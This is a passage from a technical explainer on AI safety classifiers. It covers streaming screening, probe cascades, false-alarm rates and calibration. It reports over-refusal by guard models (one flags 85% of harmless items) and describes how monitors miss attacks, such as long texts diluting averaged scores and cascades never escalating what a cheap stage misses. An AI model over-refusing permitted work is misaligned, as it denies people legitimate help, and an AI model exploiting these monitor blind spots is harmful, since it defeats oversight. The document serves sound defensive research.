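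Matched pairs are especially useful. Qwen3Guard's developers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. For Shieldstral, a language model rewrote safe texts so that they violated one category but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text then appeared twice in the training data, once with a question whose answer was "yes" and once with one whose answer was "no". This produced about 4.4 million of the model's 54.1 million examples. A developer who wanted the councillor story to pass could pair news reports that quote a slur with posts that aim the same slur at somebody, so that the model would have to learn a difference other than the word itself.

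Synthetic data can also make a classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had labelled texts and labelled them automatically, according to what the prompt had asked for. Adding these examples to the training data lowered performance. A less visible risk is that synthetic examples reflect the language model's reading of the policy. If all its violations are crude insults and all its safe texts are bland, the classifier learns nothing about the cases in between.

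Synthetic tests have a similar weakness. Shieldstral reached an F1 score of 91.3% on a machine-written test of its ability to adapt to new categories. For the test, its developers deliberately used different categories and language models from those behind the training data. The model still flagged a third of random Bluesky posts, a problem the test had not revealed.

### Models that read the policy at run time

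In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download. An operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model works through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without labeling new examples or retraining the model.

The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write. The company gave the model labelling tasks based on policies and rewarded it when its judgement matched that of human experts. Over many rounds, this favoured reasoning that led from the policy to the experts' answer. The design still relies on human labels, but uses them to teach the model how to apply a written policy rather than as a substitute for one.

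OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the released models with others:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before safeguard training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
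| gpt-oss-20b (before safeguard training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Multi-policy accuracy counts a text as correct only if the model, given several policies at once, matches the reference labels under all of them. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score only 47%, so a score of 46.3% doesn't mean that most individual verdicts were wrong. The smaller model's lead over gpt-5-thinking is too slim to mean much, though matching a much larger model is an achievement. The gain of 11 to 14 percentage points from safeguard training is more impressive.

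Reading the policy brings no clear advantage on the two public sets. The largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.3% and 82.8% in loose mode, about the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy. The newer design is attractive mainly because operators can change the policy quickly.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. It also acknowledges that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. For topics such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the relevant texts and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner can correct the small classifiers' false alarms but not their misses, because it receives only the texts they select.

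Other developers have the model write out its reasoning only in difficult cases. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) predicts how hard each policy will be to apply to a text, and reasons only about the hard ones. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that gives a quick verdict first, then a reasoned one if its confidence is low. Either approach could give the councillor story the closer reading it needs, but SingGuard's model won't recheck a wrong verdict if its confidence is high.

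The quality of the policy matters more when the model reads it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short examples close to the line. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally", say which rule takes priority when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words) worked best in early tests. Detail helps up to a point. When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules to a bare list of categories, general-purpose models flagged roughly half as many posts. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached a precision of 55% on random posts with the full policy, so nearly half its flags were still wrong.

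Exceptions are a particular weakness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each one broke. A model had to identify the exact set, usually five to seven rules out of 16 or more. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded:

| Model and task | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts as well |
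|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When the policy contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the full set. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the parts of the policy that affected that rule. An operator with a long policy can do the same, but this requires running the model many times for each text.

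For the councillor story, the newspaper might write one rule that forbids the writer from using a slur against anyone, and another that allows a news report to quote a slur and attribute it. The model should then answer that there is no violation, cite the second rule and explain that the slur is the councillor's. An editor can check that explanation but couldn't check a bare score, although OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, as the chatbot's own view. That mistake would get the councillor story flagged. They found that models also applied exceptions too readily, based on one phrase that seemed to fit, so an abusive post written to look like news might pass. The newspaper should test its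 policy on both kinds of text.

### When labellers disagree

Each of these designs relies on human judgement, either to train the model or to measure how well it works. When labellers disagree about a text, no classifier can agree with all of them. If a share q of labellers think the text breaks the policy, a single verdict can match a randomly chosen labeller at most q or 1 − q of the time, whichever is larger. For a text that splits five labellers three to two, that limit is 60%. If a fifth of a test set consists of such texts and the labellers agree on the rest, no classifier, however well trained, can match a random labeller more than 92% of the time.

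Labellers can disagree about whether the same text is safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and argues that people would probably disagree more. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guard models, and changed 27.5% of the labels from safe to harmful or the reverse. The study used borderline prompts that a strong guard model had got wrong, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower.

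High average agreement between labelers can hide disagreement about borderline texts. In the Bluesky study, the researchers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two of the researchers reviewed posts that two models had classified differently and judged which model's classification was better, kappa fell to 0.27. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether AI answers were therapeutically appropriate.

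Some of this disagreement is about where to draw the line rather than what the text says. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators labelled as hateful or merely offensive, along with the words they marked as influencing their choice. Of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words. The study compares training on the majority's label, on the share of annotators who chose each label, and on each annotator's labels separately. None of these restored accuracy on the borderline posts, though one made the model suitably uncertain about them.

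Wróbel and colleagues train Bielik Guard on the share of annotators who put a text in a category. If two out of five consider a text hateful, the model learns a target of 0.4 instead of the 0 that a majority vote would give, so its score estimates what share of people would object. Markov and colleagues point out that majority votes can also override the views of the marginalised groups a text is about. Members of the group that the councillor insulted might well object to seeing the slur in print but be outvoted. The newspaper can still decide for itself, for instance by requiring reporters to print only the word's first letter. The draft would then break the policy, and flagging it would no longer be a false alarm.

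## How can text be screened while it is still being written?

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each part as the model writes it, so a screening system has to judge the opening before the rest exists. A legitimate text can look like a violation halfway through, and each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why the check can't wait for the end

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) write in *From Judgment to Interference* that most moderation systems judge the complete output, which makes the service slow. If the service holds the text back until the check is done, the user has to wait. If it shows the text immediately, the user may read something that violates the policy before the check is finished. Either way, the model spends time finishing an answer that an earlier check could have stopped.

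The usual compromise is to check the answer in pieces. By default, AWS's Bedrock holds back each piece until its safeguards have scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as slower but more accurate than asynchronous mode, which sends text without waiting for the scan. When Microsoft introduced asynchronous filtering in 2023, it warned that some harmful text could get through before the filter flagged it, and it offered the feature only to approved customers.

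Holding text back until it has been checked need not add much delay. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which a guard model checks each sentence before the user sees it, while the main model writes the next one into a hidden buffer. They simulated answers of 160 tokens (words or parts of words), split into 16 pieces that each took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because each piece took longer to write than to check.

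### Judging an unfinished text

Accuracy is the harder problem. Suppose the pharmacist's leaflet begins: "Many medicines in an ordinary bathroom cabinet are deadly in overdose. Most families have several." The next sentences explain how to store the medicines safely and whom to call in an emergency. A classifier that reads the whole leaflet can take that advice into account, but one that has read only the first two sentences may block the text before the model writes the advice that would have cleared it. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this lack of future text as a basic weakness of streaming guards.

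Yu and colleagues measured the effect with a streaming false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that a guard model flags at any point while checking them sentence by sentence. One of their test sets, StreamSafe, contains answers that include the model's reasoning. On complete StreamSafe answers, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4%, and Llama Guard 3 had 91.8%. But when they checked the answers sentence by sentence, WildGuard flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. A guard model's score on finished texts is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave on a stream.

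Training a guard model on unfinished answers helps it screen text as it is being written. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained this way, had an average streaming false-positive rate of 7.41% across five test sets, one of which they built themselves. The rate on ordinary traffic may differ. On another of those sets, training on partial answers raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%.

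Some developers train a classifier to forecast violations. The one in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a text are, so that it can intervene before a violation appears. This helps when the next sentence would contain the dangerous detail. But it can also block a text for harmful content that the text doesn't contain and might never have contained.

When a response is blocked halfway through, Anthropic's interface returns the refusal marker in a successful response, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Software that checks only for errors could therefore treat the fragment as a finished draft. The refusals also continue until the developer removes or rephrases the part of the conversation that triggered the block, so one false alarm can lead to refusals of several later requests.

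### Anthropic's first streaming classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system designed to screen answers as they stream. It used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, both trained on examples written from a set of rules. After each token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the stream stopped if the estimate passed a threshold.

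An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version needed 23.7% more computing than an unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said in its announcement that the increase was not statistically significant.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which changed what the classifier takes as input, which texts it checks and how the system first detects a possible problem.

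### Reading the answer together with the request

The new system's exchange classifier first scores the request alone. It then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes them, using the request as context. This context can help it recognize disguised answers and clear harmless ones. At first, the safeguards used 50% more compute than a rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process every answer.

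Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. This amounts to scoring the collection and choosing the score that one conversation in a thousand reaches. The method needs no labels, but the result depends on the collection. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries.

### A cheap stage that escalates

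To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. The lightweight classifier never refuses anything itself. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

A false alarm from the lightweight classifier has almost no effect on the user, because it only sends the text to a more accurate classifier. The lightweight classifier can therefore have a low threshold. It escalated about 10% of traffic, which would be an intolerable rate if every escalation were a refusal. The accurate classifier never sees attacks that the lightweight one misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the lightweight one's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

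The screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the accurate one. If the accurate one uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 for screening everything plus 0.10 for the tenth that it escalates, or 0.43 in all. Screening accounts for 77% of that, so the largest remaining saving would come from a screen that uses less compute.

### A probe on the model's own activations

While a language model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The model has already done the expensive work, so the probe only has to multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

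z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model. W is the list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training. The sum z_t is a logit, and the second line turns it into a probability p_t that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

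A probe that scores each token separately is jumpy. One word with an unusual activation could stop a whole answer, so during training the system averages the logits over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose the word "deadly" in the leaflet gets a logit of 8, while the 15 tokens before it get −4 each. On its own, the word would have a 99.97% probability of harm, but the window's average is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. It takes a run of suspicious tokens to produce a high average. However, a window that is too long can hide a short harmful passage, and about 16 tokens worked best in tests. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

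The other change concerns the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if the harm begins only in the last paragraph. Imagine two texts with the same harmless opening, one of which goes on to give forbidden instructions while the other gives safety advice. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards "harmful" on the opening of the first text and towards "harmless" on the identical opening of the second. It ends up at about 50% for both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token:

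loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, p̄_t)

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

In these formulas, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), p̄_t is the probability calculated from the averaged logit, and ℓ is cross-entropy, an error measure that grows quickly when a prediction is confident and wrong. The constant τ, which was set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

If a harmful text has only two points, with an averaged logit of −3 in the opening and 3 later, the later point gets 99.75% of the weight, so calling the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless text, the same formula puts most of the weight on any point where the probe is confident of harm, so training focuses on the mistakes that would stop a legitimate answer. The weighted loss lets the probe rate a text as harmless until evidence of harm appears, whereas the 2025 classifier had to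 predict the final label from the opening onwards.

Both changes made the probe better at catching attacks, and using them together worked best. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. That matters because its role doesn't end when it escalates an exchange. The final score is a weighted sum of two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

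Combining the probe with the separate classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe has slightly more influence on the result. If it gives a chemist's question a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined logit is 0.3, slightly on the harmful side. Whether the system then refuses depends on the final threshold.

### What the new design saved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design:

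| System | Traffic escalated | Computing, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (rebuilt 2025 design) | None | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | None | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then accurate classifier | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

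If the probe uses almost no computing and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the computing needed per exchange falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, roughly an eighth. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In tests by people paid to attack the systems, the final version had the lowest rate of successful attacks per attempt.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was measured on a small sample, using a different version with different rules. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused more often than the two versions before it. Since the four systems did not all guard the same model, differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point may have little to do with the design.

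Escalation prevents many refusals, though. Out of a million queries, the final system would escalate about 55,000 and refuse about 500, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would go through.

Google has found similar advantages in combining a probe with a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that screen requests for help with cyberattacks. In their cascade, the probe passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

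The averages again hide who gets the most false alarms. The probe that Google selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of those security questions.

### How repeated checks add up

A low false-alarm rate per check can become a high one per text. The default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is one check for every 50 characters, so an article of 2,500 characters, or about 400 words, gets 50 checks. Suppose each has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging a legitimate text, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then:

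1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.5%

Each check is wrong once in 10,000 times, but one legitimate article in 200 gets blocked. Longer texts fare worse:

| Length of text | Checks | False alarms per text, at 0.01% per check | At 0.001% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 characters (short article) | 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 25,000 characters (short story) | 500 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 250,000 characters (short novel) | 5,000 | 39% | 4.9% |

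Real checks are rarely independent. If each one covers everything written so far, consecutive checks process nearly the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If all 50 checks wrongly flag the same texts, the false alarm rate per text stays at 0.01%. It can never exceed 0.5%, the sum of the 50 individual rates. A buyer can't tell from the rate per check alone where in that range a product falls, and should ask for the share of complete legitimate texts that get flagged at least once.

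How a system combines its scores matters greatly for long texts. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless programming requests with whole codebases attached, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They used complete requests rather than streamed answers, but in both cases, if one high score is enough for a flag, a longer text has more chances to be flagged by mistake.

| How the probe combines its scores | Harmless short requests flagged | Harmless long requests flagged | Long attacks missed |
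|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Averaging the scores across a text of 900,000 tokens avoids false alarms but also tends to miss attacks, because almost nothing in a text that long changes the average much. Taking the highest running average catches the attacks but flags more than one in eight harmless long requests. The selected probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, largely avoids both missed attacks and false alarms. Long texts therefore need not have high false-alarm rates, but developers have to test on long texts to check, because short messages won't reveal the problem.

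### Setting a limit on false alarms per text

A developer can also choose the threshold by counting whole texts from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a method called conformal risk control, or CRC. Their CRC monitor takes scores from any existing classifier and stops the answer at the first step where the score falls below a threshold λ. (The scores measure safety, so a low score is bad and a higher λ is stricter.)

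The developer first decides what share of safe texts the monitor may wrongly stop, written ε. The next step is to collect n safe texts, run the classifier on each from beginning to end and record its lowest score. Only the lowest score matters, because a text triggers an alarm if any of its scores falls below λ. The monitor then uses the largest λ that satisfies this condition:

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

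R(λ) is the share of the n texts that the threshold would stop. If it would stop k of them, the left side simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1). In effect, the method adds one imaginary safe text and assumes the monitor stops it, which guards against a sample that happens to produce unusually few false alarms.

With 199 safe texts and a limit of 5%, the condition becomes (k + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the threshold may stop at most nine of them. The developer sorts the texts by their lowest scores and sets λ to the tenth-lowest value. Each text counts once, so it doesn't matter whether a text had five checks or 500, or how closely the errors in those checks were related.

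Strict limits require many more examples. If n is below 1,999, the extra text alone exceeds a limit of 0.05%. If n is exactly 1,999, the extra text uses up the whole allowance, so the threshold must not stop any of the 1,999 texts.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If many developers each drew their own sample and followed the procedure, their false-alarm rates would average no more than ε, but some would exceed it. Schirmer and colleagues test a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It generally needs more examples and sets a more cautious threshold, so it catches less unsafe text. A limit of 0.05% with 95% confidence would require about 6,000 safe texts with no false alarms.

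In experiments on mathematical answers and harmful conversations, the CRC monitor kept false alarms within the limit on average. When it caught a wrong mathematical answer, it stopped the answer about halfway through. More complicated methods caught more wrong answers but took longer. The limits in one of these experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, far looser than a public chatbot would need, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform at a limit of 0.05%.

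Limiting false alarms also doesn't determine how many violations the monitor catches. It caught nearly all the harmful answers in one dataset using a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% in another using Llama Guard's scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a similar finding for AI agents, where a monitor can be good at ranking safe and unsafe behaviour and still give few useful first warnings at a low false-alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues can set the threshold to limit misses instead, but false alarms then rise as far as needed to meet that limit.

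The guarantee also holds only if the sample resembles the texts the monitor will check. A newspaper that sets λ using its sports reports can't rely on the same limit for its court reports, which describe violence far more often. It would need a sample that includes both, or a separate threshold for each.

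## Does a score of 0.9 mean a 90 per cent chance of a violation?

A score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a violation. Schirmer and colleagues' method needs only scores that put texts in a useful order, because it sets the threshold by counting. But many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, and people treat it as one. An editor may hold back every draft that scores 0.9, assuming that nine in ten break the policy. If only five in ten do, half the drafts she holds back comply with it.

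A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts break the policy, so that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are violations. Some products don't aim for this. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, left commercial moderation services out of their audit because the scores can't be read directly as probabilities.

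### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It starts from the classifier's confidence in its own verdict. If a text has a 0.9 probability of breaking the policy, the verdict is "violation" and the confidence is 90%. If the probability is 0.1, the verdict is "safe" and the confidence is again 90%. Researchers sort the texts into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

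ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total number of texts, acc(b) is the share of correct verdicts in the bin and conf(b) is the average confidence. An invented classifier that has judged 1,000 texts might produce these bins:

| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
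| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points, usually written as 9% or 0.09. The classifier is overconfident because in every bin it is right less often than its confidence implies. Liu and colleagues cite a convention that an ECE above 10% is poor.

When violations are rare, a low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide the errors a publisher cares about. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 drafts score 0.01, and 1% of them break the policy. The other 100 score 0.9, but only 20 of them break it. The first group has no gap between its score and its violation rate. The second has a gap of 70 points but makes up only 1% of the drafts, so the ECE is only 0.7%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several alternatives, including maximum calibration error, which reports the largest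 gap in any bin and would be 70% here. A buyer can also ask what share of the texts that scored around 0.9 were violations.

### Temperature scaling

A simple correction called temperature scaling can partly fix overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration could get worse even as neural networks made fewer mistakes, and that this correction, which has a single adjustable number, was often the most effective. It rescales the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a text breaks the policy. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the log-odds are the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe".

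A raw score of 4 on this scale means odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Temperature scaling divides every raw score z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before converting it:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

With a temperature of 2, the score of 4 becomes 2. The odds are now about 7 to 1, and the probability is 88%.

| Raw score (log-odds) | Original probability | Probability at T = 2 |
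|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 38% |
| −4 | 2% | 12% |

Temperature scaling keeps the texts in the same order, because it divides all their log-odds by the same positive number. It also leaves verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, because a probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, which stay 0 at any temperature. Scaling therefore can't remove false alarms at that threshold.

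Scaling does change the effect of other thresholds. A system with a threshold of 0.9 flags the first text in the table before scaling but not afterwards. To keep flagging the same texts, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.75.

Developers choose the temperature using labelled texts that were not in the training data. They pick the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. A text adds 0.1 to the sum if p was 90% and 6.9 if p was 0.1%. Confident mistakes add so much that a classifier that makes many of them ends up with a high temperature.

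### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues audited nine guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. On one set of requests, WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

Some of this confidence had little to do with what the text meant. Llama Guard gave a blank request a 24% probability of being a violation, and a request containing only the word "unsafe" 82%. Scores for answers also depended on the request. Llama Guard 3 gave blank answers, which couldn't break any policy, an average probability of harm of 37% after a safe request and 84% after an unsafe one.

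Liu and colleagues then tested temperature scaling by fitting each model's temperature on one small dataset and using it on all the others, as an operator without labelled texts might have to. It helped only a little. Llama Guard's average ECE on requests fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's average ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the model gives that verdict for a blank text. Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 90% for a blank text and 60% for a real one. The corrected values are 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for "safe" and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for "unsafe", so the verdict changes to "unsafe". Of the six models that could judge requests, five became slightly better calibrated, but WildGuard's ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. On answers,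 MD-Judge's ECE nearly tripled, to 33.3%.

A different kind of guard model may need less correction. LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, had the lowest average ECE of the 13 models that Lek and colleagues tested on seven datasets. These are some of their results:

| Guard model | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
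| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has a middling ECE but by far the worst negative log-likelihood, which suggests that it gave some wrong answers a probability close to 1. LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is small and inconsistent. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, LLaDA-Guard had an ECE of 15%, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3 and 24% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The figures appear to be for uncorrected scores, so fitting a temperature might let some of the other models catch up.

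Llama Guard 3's average ECE was 9.5% in this comparison, but Liu and colleagues had measured 16.1% on requests and 24.0% on answers. ECE depends on both the model and the test set, so a figure from a model's documentation may not hold for a newspaper's drafts.

### What Safety-Flag adds

A calibration figure also doesn't show whether a classifier's mistakes are false alarms or missed violations. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured calibration and both kinds of mistake on the same texts. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, and about half the items are harmful. The items include requests, chatbot answers, descriptions of immoral acts and statements about groups of people. Six open general-purpose models chose whether to flag each item. Hu calculated each model's confidence from the logits of the two options, then fitted one temperature per model on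 half the items and measured ECE on the other half.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 11.8% |

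Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama and Mistral flagged a sentence in which the writer said coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, perhaps because the statement contains no slur.

A well-calibrated model can still classify badly. Before scaling, OLMo tied with Qwen2.5-32B for the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but it missed more than half the harmful items. An average ECE can also hide a large difference between harmful and benign items. Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence.

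Scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and values above 1 indicate overconfidence. These reductions in error are much larger than those Liu and colleagues found, probably in large part because Hu fitted each temperature on items from the same seven benchmarks. They are a fair guide to what an operator could gain by labelling a sample of its own texts. But Llama still flags 85% of benign items after scaling, though with lower probabilities.

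The error rates can depend heavily on how the prompt labels the answers. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false-positive rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo went from missing 80% of immoral acts to flagging 73% of acceptable ones. Rewording the instructions usually had less effect on whether a model flagged too much or too little. All six models are also old by 2026 standards. A newer one, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of benign items and missed 19% of harmful ones, but its interface doesn't provide the logits needed to check its calibration in the same way.

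Hu ran four dedicated guard models on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out the one on everyday morality because the guards' policies don't cover it.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 9.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 7.6% |
| Average of the six general models | 33% | 18% | 20.5% |

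All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated. However, WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names, which inflates their results. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the violations it missed were of types outside that policy.

### When violations are rare

Half the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, so the odds that a text is harmful start out even, and a calibrated score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 1. In a stream where 0.1% of texts are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same score raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of only 0.9%. A text in that stream would need a score of 0.999, as calibrated on Safety-Flag, to be as likely as not to break the policy.

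On the log-odds scale, the correction is an addition:

z_stream = z_balanced + ln(π / (1 − π))

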